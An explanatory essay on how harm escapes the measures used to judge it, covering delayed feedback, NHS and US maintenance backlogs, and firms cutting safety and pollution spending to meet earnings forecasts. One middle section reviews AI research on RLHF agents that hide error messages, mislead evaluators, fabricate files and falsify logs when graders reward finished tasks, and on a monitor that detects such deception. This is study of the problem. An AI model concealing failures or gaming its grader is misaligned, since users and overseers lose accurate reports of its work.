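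Delay can hide harm because the evidence reaches the signal too late to affect the judgement, as when a roof leaks years after its owner stopped maintaining it. Hoagg and Bernstein describe systems that first respond in the right direction and then reverse. In one, after a steady input begins, the output rises to about 0.21 at time 0.5, falls back through zero at about 1.26 and settles at −1. Anyone who judges the result at time 1 records a gain. A short judging period can also make a good policy look harmful. Hoagg and Bernstein imagine a central bank that cuts interest rates and sees the economy shrink at first, so supporters abandon a plan that would have worked.

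In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how delaying feedback affects chatbots. Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The researchers trained shopping assistants in two ways, using another language model to play the customer. One assistant learned from ratings the simulated customer gave at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings the customer gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other for a product with a required feature, such as an 8K screen.

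| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest available price. The two assistants' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant. In a related training run with simulated customers, satisfaction rose steadily under immediate feedback while true utility fell below zero. The evidence comes from small models and an artificial shop, but it is unusually direct because the researchers measured both ratings and true utility for the same people.

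Compensation hides harm when other people's work keeps the signal steady. A thermostat similarly keeps a room at 20 degrees when a window is open, and only the gas bill changes. In the corrosion example, the rising effort might come from technicians in another department, just as reviewers may absorb the extra work of checking an AI system's output. Their hours are then recorded separately from x, if at all. The harm usually becomes visible when the helpers run out of capacity. If effort cannot exceed 0.5, the controller can no longer hold x at 1 from week 17. By then h is about 40, so x first dips when the damage is already more than twice what it was in week 10.

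Harm can also be spread so thinly that no single person can distinguish it from ordinary variation. Suppose a software change adds one minute a day to the work of each of 1,000 employees, or nearly 17 hours in total. If the time each employee spends on the affected tasks typically varies by 20 minutes from day to day, she would need about 3,200 days of records before the change and as many after it to detect the extra minute with reasonable confidence. Pooling records from all 1,000 employees would reduce this to about four days on each side, provided the daily variation in one employee's time is unrelated to that in another's. The rank test doesn't account for this difficulty because it is based on exact readings. When ε is 0.01, an error of 0.05 in the readings of x or u can produce an error of 5 in the estimate of h.

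### When evaluators see only part of the work

In the corrosion example, the controller hides the damage by working harder. A policy can also hide damage by changing what the judge sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this possibility for RLHF. In the model, the AI system sees the full state of its environment, while a human evaluator sees only some observations, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer the work with the higher expected value under that belief. The training method treats these preferences as if the evaluator had seen everything, so with enough comparisons it rewards the AI for how good its work looks to the evaluator.

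Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's errors into overestimation and underestimation. On average,

judged value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

They then define two failures, each relative to a reference policy. *Deceptive inflation* means that the AI increases both the average overestimation and its judged value. *Overjustification* means that the AI reduces the average underestimation but lowers the true value of its work. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends an entire hour-long meeting explaining last week's work to an advisor, when 15 minutes would have been enough. The advisor is better informed, but the meeting is less useful because it leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

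Their main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. If training selects the policy with the highest judged value, and that policy has a higher judged value but a lower true value than the best policy, then it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best policy. This is because, by the equation above, its overestimation must be higher or its underestimation lower. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality, in which the selected policy's advantage from evaluation errors must be at least as large as its loss in true value.

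In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI agent has installed a graphics driver and can now install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs the driver. It can install CUDA and log everything, install it with a command that suppresses error messages, or skip it. A success is worth 11 in total, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and skipping 1. Suppose installation succeeds half the time. An evaluator who sees no message about CUDA thinks it equally likely that the agent skipped it or hid a failure, and so values such a log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

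| What the agent does | True value | Judged value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Skips CUDA | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training selects the agent that hides errors, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive. A log with no errors looks better than one that shows a failure, so hiding errors raises the agent's judged value by 1. It also lowers the agent's true value by 0.5, because the user would rather know about a failure.

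In this example, the agent does better by logging honestly if the evaluator is suspicious enough to think that a silent log has more than a five-in-six chance of concealing a failure. But suspicion can cause the other problem, overjustification, in which the agent does worse work in order to have something to show. Suppose that installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so that skipping CUDA is the best choice, and that the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The evaluator then values an honest decision to skip at −4.4, so the agent does better in training by attempting the installation and logging the likely failure, even though the attempt has a true value of −2.5 and skipping is worth 1.

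### Can the training method correct for the missing information?

If developers knew exactly what evaluators believed on seeing each log, they could try to account for those beliefs when interpreting the feedback. Lang and colleagues prove that this sometimes works. Developers can then infer the true values up to a constant and what the paper calls the ambiguity, which is the set of all changes in value that would leave the evaluator's choices the same. The ambiguity resembles the unobservable h in the corrosion example, where different amounts of corrosion produce identical readings.

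In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have suppressed an error, so the developers cannot tell from the comparisons how much the evaluator values success with error messages on and success with them off separately. The comparisons are consistent with a very high value for success with error messages off, which could lead the agent to keep hiding failures even though the developers have modelled the evaluator correctly.

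Lang and colleagues tested ordinary and corrected training in four small simulated settings. Ordinary training missed the best policy in all four, and the corrected version found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about values.

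These results assume a simplified evaluator who calculates expected values and does not know which policy produced the work. An evaluator who knew the policy and the environment perfectly would make no error on average, even without seeing the log. People know far less than that, but they learn from experience. A company that catches an agent hiding errors will interpret that agent's next log differently if it shows no errors. The theorem gives a strong reason to expect problems when evaluators see too little, but it doesn't show how often real training causes them.

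Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to make the correction more realistic by modeling an evaluator's beliefs about a smaller set of features, since nobody can list beliefs about every possible sequence of events. They mention an early experiment in which evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought the hand was holding a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If developers knew about this mistake, they could attribute the approval to the belief that the hand was holding the ball, and train the robot to hold it. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluators' beliefs about what they see cover, in a linear sense, all the combinations of features that can occur. They suggest using large AI models to represent these beliefs but have not tested the idea.

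### Evidence from trained models

Experiments with language models suggest that the problem extends beyond toy examples. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. For comparison, the researchers trained models with rewards only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell, and evaluators' mistaken approvals increased much less than under the imperfect reward. This suggests that the imperfect reward contributed to the problem, since the same kind of training misled people less when the reward covered what mattered.

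Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested agents built on 11 popular language models when something prevented them from doing a task properly. The agents typically concealed the failure from the user by guessing results, replacing unavailable sources with others or making up files. Instructions against such behaviour reduced it only a little. The study does not establish that partial feedback during training causes this behaviour.

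*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an earlier and a later version of a model from the same reinforcement learning run, testing each under two opposite beliefs. In one, the grader rewarded finished tasks while the company's leaders demanded honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders demanded finished tasks. The earlier version behaved much the same under both beliefs. The later version was far more willing to break a promise or falsify a log when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and its rate of broken promises fell to 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. More training seems to have made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

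An AI system that hides information may still have the right goals. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals sometimes has reason to show that person less. For example, it might leave out details if the person would make fewer mistakes with a simpler choice. An auditor who finds that an agent has suppressed messages would therefore still have to check whether the user was worse off as a result.

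Li and colleagues propose having a second AI system read everything the agent did. This monitor looks for deception, a separate verifier checks what it flags, and the agent loses reward for confirmed cases. They prove that honest behaviour is the only stable outcome if the verifier is perfect and the expected penalty always exceeds the advantage from misleading the evaluator. In the first CUDA example, an average penalty above 1.5 would be enough to stop the agent from hiding errors. In experiments with small language models, the method reduced deception by 26% more than the best alternative in a role-playing task and raised honest task success by 15% in a search task and 40% in a shopping task. It also worked when the monitor was less capable than the agent. Such a monitor can find a suppressed error message in the record of the agent's work, but it could not detect a permission change that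 a background rule makes a week after the record ends.

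## Costs moved into the future: deferred maintenance

A building that misses a year's repairs usually looks much the same at the end of that year, but the savings appear in the accounts immediately. Suppose an organisation's buildings need repairs costing 100 every year and it spends only 80. Its manager looks thrifty for spending 20 less, but that 20 is added to the *maintenance backlog*, the estimated cost of repairs that are due but not done.

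### How a backlog grows

Repairs tend to become more expensive while they wait, because a leaking roof also ruins the ceiling below it. If their cost rises at a rate g each year, then

next year's backlog = this year's backlog × (1 + g) + new needs − repairs done.

If g is 5% and the organisation starts without a backlog, after ten years it has saved 200 and has a backlog of about 252.

The true rate may be higher. *Maintaining public service facilities* (2025), by the UK's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, cites a government estimate that deferring repairs can raise their cost by more than 50% in two to four years. That is about 11% a year over four years, or 22% a year over two.

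| Years | Total saved | Backlog if g is 5% | Backlog if g is 11% | Backlog if g is 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 100 | 111 | 125 | 155 |
| 10 | 200 | 252 | 334 | 573 |

The equation has the same form as the one for corrosion inside the machine, and its multiplier is also above 1, so the backlog keeps growing after the underspending stops. In the 5% case, an organisation that went back to spending 100 a year after year ten would see its backlog rise by nearly 13 in the following year. To clear the backlog in another ten years, the organisation would have to spend about 133 a year.

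Whether this is a net loss depends partly on what the organisation did with the savings. If it used them to avoid borrowing at 5%, the savings would also be worth 252 after ten years, and the organisation would break even. If the borrowing rate was 3%, the savings would be worth only 229, and the organisation would lose about 22. Neither calculation includes what the people using the buildings put up with in the meantime.

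### Two budgets in the English NHS

The Treasury gives each UK government department a capital budget for investment and a separate budget for daily running costs such as wages. According to the National Audit Office, the daily budget covers like-for-like replacement, while the capital budget covers work that improves a building or extends its life. Much of the repair work in the National Health Service (NHS) therefore depends on the capital budget, which the health department can cut without cancelling any appointments that year.

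The Treasury's guidance was that departments should not move capital money into daily spending. The health department began moving it in 2014-15, at first with approval during the year and from 2016 under a special exemption from the Treasury. The National Audit Office's *Review of capital expenditure in the NHS* (2020) gives the amounts moved, which total £4.3 billion over five years. It also gives the cost of "high-risk" repairs, which hospitals need urgently to prevent catastrophic failure, major disruption to care or serious injury.

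| Financial year | Moved from capital to daily spending | High-risk backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 2013-14 | 0 | £0.4bn |
| 2014-15 | £0.64bn | £0.5bn |
| 2015-16 | £0.95bn | £0.8bn |
| 2016-17 | £1.2bn | £0.9bn |
| 2017-18 | £1.0bn | £1.0bn |
| 2018-19 | £0.5bn | £1.1bn |

NHS trusts, the public bodies that run England's hospitals, fell into a combined deficit in 2013-14, which reached £2.4 billion by 2015-16. The transfers helped pay for current services. In November 2015 the government announced capital investment of £4.8 billion a year. Three months later the department moved £950 million of that year's money into daily spending, leaving £3.7 billion for capital.

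The department acknowledged that the transfers were not ideal, but judged them to be in patients' best interests while the NHS dealt with its financial problems. The department had authority over both budgets and knew how much it was taking from the capital budget, but it made this trade-off without knowing, even roughly, what patients would lose. Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts found in March 2018 that the department had not assessed how the transfers were affecting patient services. A year later, the department still could not give the committee a measure of the effect.

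The transfers do not fully explain the deferred maintenance. The department and NHS England, the body that runs the service nationally, told the National Audit Office that some of the money could never have paid for repairs, such as the part meant for software that the NHS used to buy and now rents. The department also left £2.7 billion of its capital budget unspent between 2010-11 and 2018-19. Trusts said that late funding decisions had given them too little time to carry out their plans.

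### The backlog since 2023

Every NHS trust has to report the state of its buildings each year. NHS England's *Estates Returns Information Collection, Summary page and dataset for ERIC 2024/25*, the official release for the year to March 2025, puts the maintenance backlog at £15.9 billion. *Cost to clear NHS backlog maintenance rises to over £17.3 billion* (2026), by BCIS, a company that supplies building-cost data, covers the following year.

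| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog | £13.8bn | £15.91bn | £17.35bn |
| Spending to reduce the backlog | | £1.02bn | £1.65bn |
| Clinical incidents caused by building failures | | 4,100 | 6,697 |

The backlog rose by £1.44 billion in 2025/26 even though trusts spent £1.65 billion on reducing it. If each pound spent removed a pound of backlog, rising costs and new needs added about £3.1 billion. The same calculation for the year before gives a little over £3 billion. So the backlog seems to have grown more slowly in 2025/26 because trusts did more repairs, while rising costs and new needs added about as much as before. Trusts would have had to spend nearly twice as much to stop the backlog from growing.

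Clinical incidents rose by 63% in a year, but this overstates the trend because 2024/25 had unusually few. The latest figure is 24% above the National Audit Office's average for the five years before 2024/25, which was about 5,400 incidents a year. In one such incident, in March 2024, parts of the ceilings at Stepping Hill hospital in Stockport collapsed, and the hospital had to evacuate patients and cancel procedures.

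Incidents rose in the same year as spending on repairs. A pipe that bursts this year has usually been corroding for many years, so one year of extra repairs may do little to reduce the count. The count is also unreliable. LBC's *Mothers forced to give birth in crumbling NHS wards* reports an NHS England review that found nearly 15,000 incidents in maternity and neonatal units alone over the three years to March 2023. That is nearly 5,000 a year, when the count for the whole NHS averaged about 5,400, so the two counts are almost certainly based on different definitions.

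The health department moved another £0.9 billion from its capital budget into daily spending in 2023-24. In autumn 2026 ministers cut NHS capital by £1 billion over four years, according to UA.News' *UK government has not estimated cost of repairing maternity units in England*, which summarises a Guardian report. The Lowdown, a campaigning outlet, had said in *Budget set to cut NHS capital funds* (2026) that the money would help pay for defence.

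### US federal buildings

The US government's backlog is larger and has grown at a similar pace. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2025) reports that the backlog for military and civilian buildings grew from $171 billion in 2017 to $370 billion in 2024. The Defense Department's backlog alone grew from $137 billion in fiscal 2020 to an estimated $285 billion in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Installation Maintenance* (2026).

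The Defense Department uses a model to estimate how much money its facilities need each year for regular upkeep. Since 2014 its goal has been to fund at least 90% of that amount. The Army, Navy and Air Force have generally asked for about 80%, the same share as in the example above.

That gap alone seems too small to explain the $148 billion rise in the backlog. The department asked for nearly $20 billion in fiscal 2025 for upkeep, restoration and modernisation together. Even if all of it had been for upkeep, and had covered only 80% of the need, the shortfall would have been $5 billion a year, or $25 billion over five years. For the equation to produce the full rise, the existing backlog must also have grown by about 13% a year. Deterioration could account for some of this growth, but so could higher prices, revised estimates or a model that understates what the buildings need.

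GAO found examples of deferred maintenance on its visits to military bases. At Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, the parking area for B-52 bombers is more than 30 years past its expected life. By September 2024 the base had replaced only about a third of it, and officials estimated that they had spent about $3.5 million patching the old pavement. At Naval Station Norfolk in Virginia, housing officials found what looked like mould in a barracks in late 2023. The maintenance office declined to test it because of the cost of testing and any treatment that might follow. The housing officials closed two rooms, and the problem was still there in February 2026. Until someone tests the growth, the need to remove it is unconfirmed, so the work is probably less likely to be funded than confirmed repairs.

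Deferred maintenance often affects people who have little say in the budget. Officials at military bases told GAO that they most often delay maintenance on lower-priority facilities, such as living quarters and childcare centres.

### Is a backlog a liability?

According to GAO, US agencies have reported estimates of their maintenance backlogs since 1996. Under *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 42*, they present these estimates as "required supplementary information", which accompanies the annual financial statements but is not part of them. The backlog is therefore not a liability on the balance sheet, and postponing a repair adds nothing to the year's reported costs. An agency that postpones roof repairs will report lower costs that year than an otherwise identical agency that makes them.

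Accountants generally do not record deferred maintenance as a liability, because a liability is normally an existing obligation that arose from a past event. An agency owes money to a roofer who has finished a job, but if it has only postponed the job, it owes nobody anything yet and might sell the building instead. Depreciation does not capture the postponed work either, because accountants usually write off a building's cost on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well its owner maintains it.

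Supplementary figures on deferred maintenance are more useful when agencies explain them. After GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2023) criticised how little agencies explained about their estimates, the White House budget office changed its guidance in May 2024 to require agencies to describe their methods and give the minimum amount needed to keep their most important facilities usable. The Energy Department has since reported that about 37% of its 2025 backlog is for buildings it considers critical to its mission. The rest may matter much less, so backlogs of the same dollar value can do different amounts of harm.

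### How much of the rise is real

Estimates of a maintenance backlog can rise for reasons other than decay caused by governments saving on repairs. The most obvious is inflation.

General inflation explains only part of the increase in the NHS maintenance backlog. The National Audit Office calculates that the backlog more than doubled in constant prices, from £5.6 billion in 2014-15 to £13.8 billion in 2023-24. But building costs may have risen faster than general prices. BCIS reports an "inflation element" of £560 million in the 2025/26 estimate. If rising prices added that amount during the year, they account for almost two fifths of the year's increase.

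Age matters too. In 2016-17, 14% of the NHS estate by floor area predated the NHS's founding in 1948, and British officials say that many public buildings are reaching the end of their intended lives at the same time. But underspending is still part of this explanation. In the equation, ageing raises new needs, and the backlog grows only if the owner doesn't increase repairs to match, though most owners can foresee when an ageing building will need more work.

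Changes in measurement are a more serious problem, because they can raise the estimate even when the buildings haven't changed. US National Park Service officials told GAO that in fiscal 2021 they added 35% to their estimates for all assets except transport, to cover costs such as design and construction management. GAO's 2023 report covered four civilian agencies whose combined backlog rose by 83% in five years. At three of them, the methods used, or changes to those methods, contributed to increases of up to 40% in a single year.

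Estimates also depend heavily on what is counted. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Deferred Maintenance Backlog for the Military Services' Buildings* (2024) found about $50 billion of deferred maintenance in 2020. The Defense Department's figure for that year was $137 billion, but it covered facilities worldwide, while the budget office counted only buildings in the United States and its territories.

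The NHS figures have a similar weakness. The data-quality statement in NHS England's *Estates Returns Information Collection, Summary page and dataset for ERIC 2022/23* says that reviewers criticised the 2014/15 data and that officials have since worked with trusts to improve reporting. The transfers out of the capital budget also began in 2014/15, so the rise in high-risk repairs from £0.5 billion to £0.8 billion the following year could reflect worse buildings, better reporting or both. In constant prices, the total backlog later rose by 35% in 2019-20 and then fell slightly, and the condition of hospital buildings is unlikely to have changed that unevenly.

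The reported total may also be too low. Trusts estimate their own backlogs, and a 2017 government review by Sir Robert Naylor called the total a "substantial underestimate" because trusts had no real incentive to report it accurately.

Some of the damage can be measured without estimating repair costs. The prison service in England and Wales has indefinitely closed more than 4,100 cells since 2010 because they were dilapidated. That is more than the combined capacity of its two newest prisons. The National Audit Office cites this as an example of an organisation prioritising new buildings over existing ones. A count of new places alone would not include these closures.

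The evidence that repairs have fallen behind needs seems strong. How much the transfers added to the NHS backlog is far less certain, because nobody knows how much it would have grown without them. The £4.3 billion was about twice the increase in the backlog over the same five years, so it could have made a large difference if trusts had been able to spend it on repairs.

### Who could see the harm

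Moving £1 billion out of the capital budget made the NHS's day-to-day finances look £1 billion better, but those finances did not show what had happened to the buildings. The harm was silent only in this sense, since the NHS publishes backlog figures for individual trusts and sites.

Officials and ministers often have little reason to look beyond the current year. The National Audit Office points out that maintenance pays off slowly, and that by then the people who paid for it have often moved to other jobs, leaving their successors to take the credit. (Managers of a firm that is about to miss its earnings target have a similar reason to cut spending with distant benefits.)

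The published number also leaves out the consequences of delaying repairs. It includes the cost of repairing a ventilation system, for example, but not the cost of the operations a hospital cancels when the system fails, and the two may have little to do with each other. The health department could not give Parliament the second figure. GAO found that the Defense Department had likewise not fully determined the risks of funding maintenance below the recommended level. Patients may first notice a backlog when their surgery is cancelled. *Another year, another leak*, from the British health think tank the King's Fund, describes people who learn on the day of their surgery that it cannot go ahead because the theatre's ventilation has failed.

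Some of the cost of deferring maintenance returns to the daily budget as other spending. One mental health trust told the National Audit Office that it had not been able to remove all the fixtures patients might use to harm themselves. It hired extra staff, usually through an agency, to watch over the patients. This appears in the accounts as a staffing cost, so a trust's overspending on agency workers may be due to problems with its buildings.

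Other backlogs are hidden because nobody has reported them to central government. In 2022-23 the Cabinet Office, which oversees government property, received data on the condition of only 64% of the buildings that its annual report was supposed to cover. It fears that the rest are in the worst condition.

### When it makes sense to wait

None of this means that an owner should do every repair as soon as it falls due. Let C be the cost of a repair today, d the harm that a year's delay would cause, and r the return on the best other use of the money. Waiting a year is worthwhile if

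g + d/C < r.

If a repair costs 100 now and becomes 5% more expensive each year, and a year's delay does harm worth 10, waiting a year makes sense only if the money can earn more than 15% elsewhere. Putting off repainting an office might easily pass this test, but putting off repairs to a hospital's fire alarm probably would not, although the harm is much harder to price in that case.

An owner who plans to demolish a building in three years can avoid the repair altogether, unless three years of harm would cost more than C. US Energy Department officials explained much of their backlog this way, according to FEDweek, a news service for federal employees. Many of the buildings were near the end of their lives and the department had already identified replacements, so it did only the maintenance needed to keep them working. A backlog that includes such buildings overstates what the owner should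 spend.

A government may also decide that the money will do more good elsewhere. The King's Fund suggests that ministers could put a growing share of NHS capital into care outside hospitals and admit that some hospitals will decline in the meantime. It notes that a rising backlog would then be part of the plan, and that the current figures don't show whether the government is on track. Admitting the decline wouldn't help patients in those hospitals, but it would let Parliament weigh their losses against the gains.

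However, plans to replace a building are often delayed. A new hangar at Andersen Air Force Base in Guam is several years late, and until it opens, the base has to maintain its older hangars and fly aircraft elsewhere for repainting. The British government has delayed parts of its programme to build new hospitals, and The King's Fund warns that if there is further delay, the hospitals in the worst condition would end up spending their money on emergency repairs.

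## Costs moved to other people: firms under earnings pressure

Managers of listed companies also work to an annual figure, but theirs has a sharp threshold. Analysts forecast each company's earnings per share, and investors compare the result with the average forecast, called the consensus. Falling just short can sharply lower the share price. eBay missed the consensus for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent, and its share price fell 22%, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

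Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $20 each, and analysts' consensus forecast is earnings of $1.00 a share. Late in the year, its managers see that earnings are heading for 99 cents. Ignoring tax, they need another $1 million of profit, which they could find by skipping safety training, maintenance or pollution control. If missing the forecast would lower the share price by even 5%, shareholders would lose $100 million, so skipping this spending looks attractive even if it costs the company several million dollars later. The managers would not have this reason to skip it if earnings were heading for $1.20, which is already above the forecast, or for 60 cents, which is too far below it for the savings to make up the difference.

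Reported profit includes the full $1 million saving but little or nothing of what an injured worker or a neighbour with dirtier air loses.

### Changing the business to reach a target

*Real earnings management* means changing a company's operations, rather than its bookkeeping, to reach an earnings target. A company can raise its profit through bookkeeping alone, for example by lowering its estimate of how many customers will fail to pay their bills. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, looked for three kinds of operational change.

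The simplest way for a company to raise its reported profit is to cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising, training and maintenance. These costs generally count against profit in the year the company incurs them, so a cut raises profit at once, while the benefits would mostly have come later. A company can also offer discounts late in the year to bring sales forward.

The third method is to make more goods than the company can sell. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $1 million and sells 10,000 units. If it makes 10,000, accountants assign $100 of fixed cost to each, and the whole $1 million is deducted from this year's profit. If it makes 12,500, they assign $80 to each. Only the $800,000 assigned to the units sold is then deducted, and the other $200,000 is recorded as part of the value of the unsold stock. Reported profit rises by $200,000, although the company has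 sold no more goods and has spent more on materials.

Managers may prefer these methods to adjusting the accounts because an auditor can challenge an estimate of bad debts but has little basis for challenging a decision to train fewer people. Roychowdhury also points out that waiting until the year ends is risky, because the shortfall may be larger than any accounting adjustment could cover, and by then it is too late to change the year's operations.

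His study covered 21,758 annual results from 4,252 American companies between 1987 and 2001. He treated 503 of these results as suspect because they showed a profit of less than 0.5% of the company's assets, just enough to avoid a loss. Discretionary spending averaged 37% of assets in the suspect cases and 44% in the rest. Struggling companies might spend less anyway, so he also used the previous year's sales to estimate normal spending for each industry and year, and measured how far each company departed from it. The results were consistent with all three methods. His evidence that companies do the same to meet analysts' forecasts was weaker, which matters here because the later studies of injuries and pollution rely on forecasts.

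A survey of 401 financial executives by Graham et al. (2005) gives more direct evidence of motive. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. The survey also described a worthwhile project, with a return of 16% against a 12% cost of capital, that would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. On average, the executives put the chance that their company would go ahead at 80% if it would still meet analysts' consensus forecast, and at 59% if the project would cause it to miss the forecast.

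One chief financial officer said their company would defer or eliminate maintenance to meet an earnings target, even if the equipment would then need replacing sooner. Another described several years of "band aid" maintenance to protect earnings, when refurbishing the plant all at once would have been worth more. Of 20 executives interviewed, 15 thought every company would or should take steps like these, within the accounting rules and as long as the sacrifice was not too large.

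Bonuses seem to be a minor motive. Only 40% of the executives agreed that companies try to meet targets so that employees receive bonuses, while 86% cited credibility with investors and 77% the reputation of the management team. Executives may be more willing to admit to respectable motives. But if their answers are roughly right, weakening bonuses, the remedy implied by the multitask model, would leave much of the pressure in place. Surveys also cannot establish how often managers actually make such cuts or whom the cuts hurt.

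### Comparing firms that just meet forecasts

Outsiders rarely see a manager cancel a training course to meet an earnings forecast, so researchers look for companies whose earnings are consistent with such decisions. They usually pick companies that matched analysts' consensus forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, and compare them with companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. They compare the two groups on an outcome that the companies' accountants don't produce, such as the number of injuries at their factories.

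This comparison identifies pressured companies only roughly. Some companies land in the "just met" group by luck, and some that cut spending still miss the forecast. Both errors tend to make the measured difference too small. If only a third of the "just met" group had cut safety spending, and no company in the comparison group had, an average gap of 12% in injuries would mean a gap of 36% at the companies that made the cuts.

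*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) used injury records that American employers submitted to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The data cover 868 companies from 2002 to 2011 and include more than 35,000 annual records from individual workplaces, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The median workplace had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees if its parent company had only just met the earnings forecast, and 3.69 otherwise.

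The Pump Handle reports that the gap in injury rates averaged about 12% after controls for workplace and company characteristics, with estimates ranging from 5% to 15%. In a workplace with 1,000 employees and 37 injuries a year, 12% means four or five more injuries.

Caskey and Ozel looked for two mechanisms, cuts to safety spending and faster work. At companies that had just met forecasts, injuries were higher where discretionary spending had fallen abnormally and where output per employee had risen. Neither measure is very precise. Companies do not publish what they spend on safety, so the researchers used a much broader category of spending. At these companies, 10% more output per employee went with only about 1% more injuries relative to the others, which seems too little for faster work alone to explain the gap in injuries.

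**Toxic releases.** UCLA Anderson Review also summarises a 2022 study of toxic releases by American manufacturers. It used the annual reports that plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 559 companies between 1994 and 2018. The researchers estimated an equation of the form

ln(1 + release) = β × (just met the forecast) + controls + company effect + industry-year effect.

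The company effect makes the equation compare each company with itself in other years, so a chemical maker's usual level of releases does not affect the estimate. The industry-year effect removes changes that affect a whole industry, such as a recession. The controls include the company's size, sales, investment and debt. The estimate of β was 0.137, and e^0.137 is about 1.147, so releases were about 15% higher in years when a company just met its forecast.

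The direction of this result is more certain than its size. When the researchers took the logarithm of the release without first adding 1, β was 0.222 for companies and 0.078 for plants, which correspond to increases of 25% and 8%.

Texas Instruments illustrates the suspected mechanism. In 2009 it only just met its forecast and released an additional 6.4 tons of hydrogen fluoride, a by-product of making chips. Factories remove this gas with scrubbers, which they can switch off and on again. The researchers estimated that treating 6.4 tons would have cost about 10 cents a share, but they used data from Intel, another chipmaker, and warned that the figure might not be right for Texas Instruments. The example also doesn't establish that the company switched its scrubbers off. Across the whole sample, though, production costs fell relative to sales in the suspect years while production did not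 rise, as we would expect if companies were saving on pollution control.

Companies with high environmental ratings polluted less on average, but their releases rose more than other companies' when they narrowly met an earnings forecast. The researchers had expected them to resist this temptation. Within a company, the increase was also larger at plants with cleaner records. The researchers suggest that a good record gives a company "pollution slack", because regulators and the public are more forgiving of one bad year. Investors who used the rating to avoid this kind of short-termism would therefore have picked companies more prone to it.

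The third study, *Gone with the wind* by Liu, Shen and colleagues, covers sulphur dioxide emissions by Chinese manufacturers from 2003 to 2012. The Smith School of Business, where two of the researchers work, reports that companies under earnings pressure released 0.257 kg more sulphur dioxide for every 1,000 yuan of output, an increase of 26.7%. For a factory that produces 100 million yuan of output a year, that is nearly 26 extra tonnes. The same two researchers, Welker and Zhang (2021), explain in *When companies massage the books, the environment takes a hit* that a company can turn its scrubbers off to save money and return them to full power when an inspection is near.

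The increase varied widely. It was smaller where monitoring was strict, as in zones the government had designated for acid-rain control and in cities hosting events such as the 2008 Olympics. It was larger at companies that mattered to the local economy. These companies' taxes help fund the local regulator. The toxic-release researchers, who reviewed these results, report that the increase appeared only at companies owned by the central government, not at private companies or those owned by local governments. The 26.7% average is therefore a poor guide to what a typical private manufacturer does.

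All three studies found a weaker link where the harm was more likely to cost the company something:

| Outcome | Where the link was stronger | Where it was weaker or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries, US | Little union presence, cheap injury insurance, few government contracts | Strong unions, expensive injury insurance, many government contracts |
| Toxic releases, US | Chemicals that plants report once a year | Lead, ozone and sulphur dioxide, which regulators monitor in real time |
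| Sulphur dioxide, China | Central state-owned companies, weak local enforcement | Acid-rain control zones, Olympic cities, private companies |

Workplace injuries can reduce a company's own earnings. Injury insurance becomes more expensive after accidents, and governments may refuse contracts to companies with poor safety records. Among companies that had just met forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower where unions were strong and 4.8% lower in states with high insurance premiums. These differences are hard to explain if the link between forecasts and harm is a coincidence. They fit the idea that managers neglect an unmeasured outcome less when some of the damage also affects the measured one.

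### Other explanations

None of these studies assigned earnings pressure at random, so something else, most obviously a busy year, could cause both the earnings result and the harm. A factory with more orders than it expected may run longer hours, injure more workers, emit more gas and push its parent company just over the forecast. But a very busy year should push the company well past the forecast, and companies that beat it comfortably did not have the same increase in injuries or toxic releases. The toxic-release study made a sharper comparison with companies that had just missed the forecast, and found higher releases only among those that had just met it.

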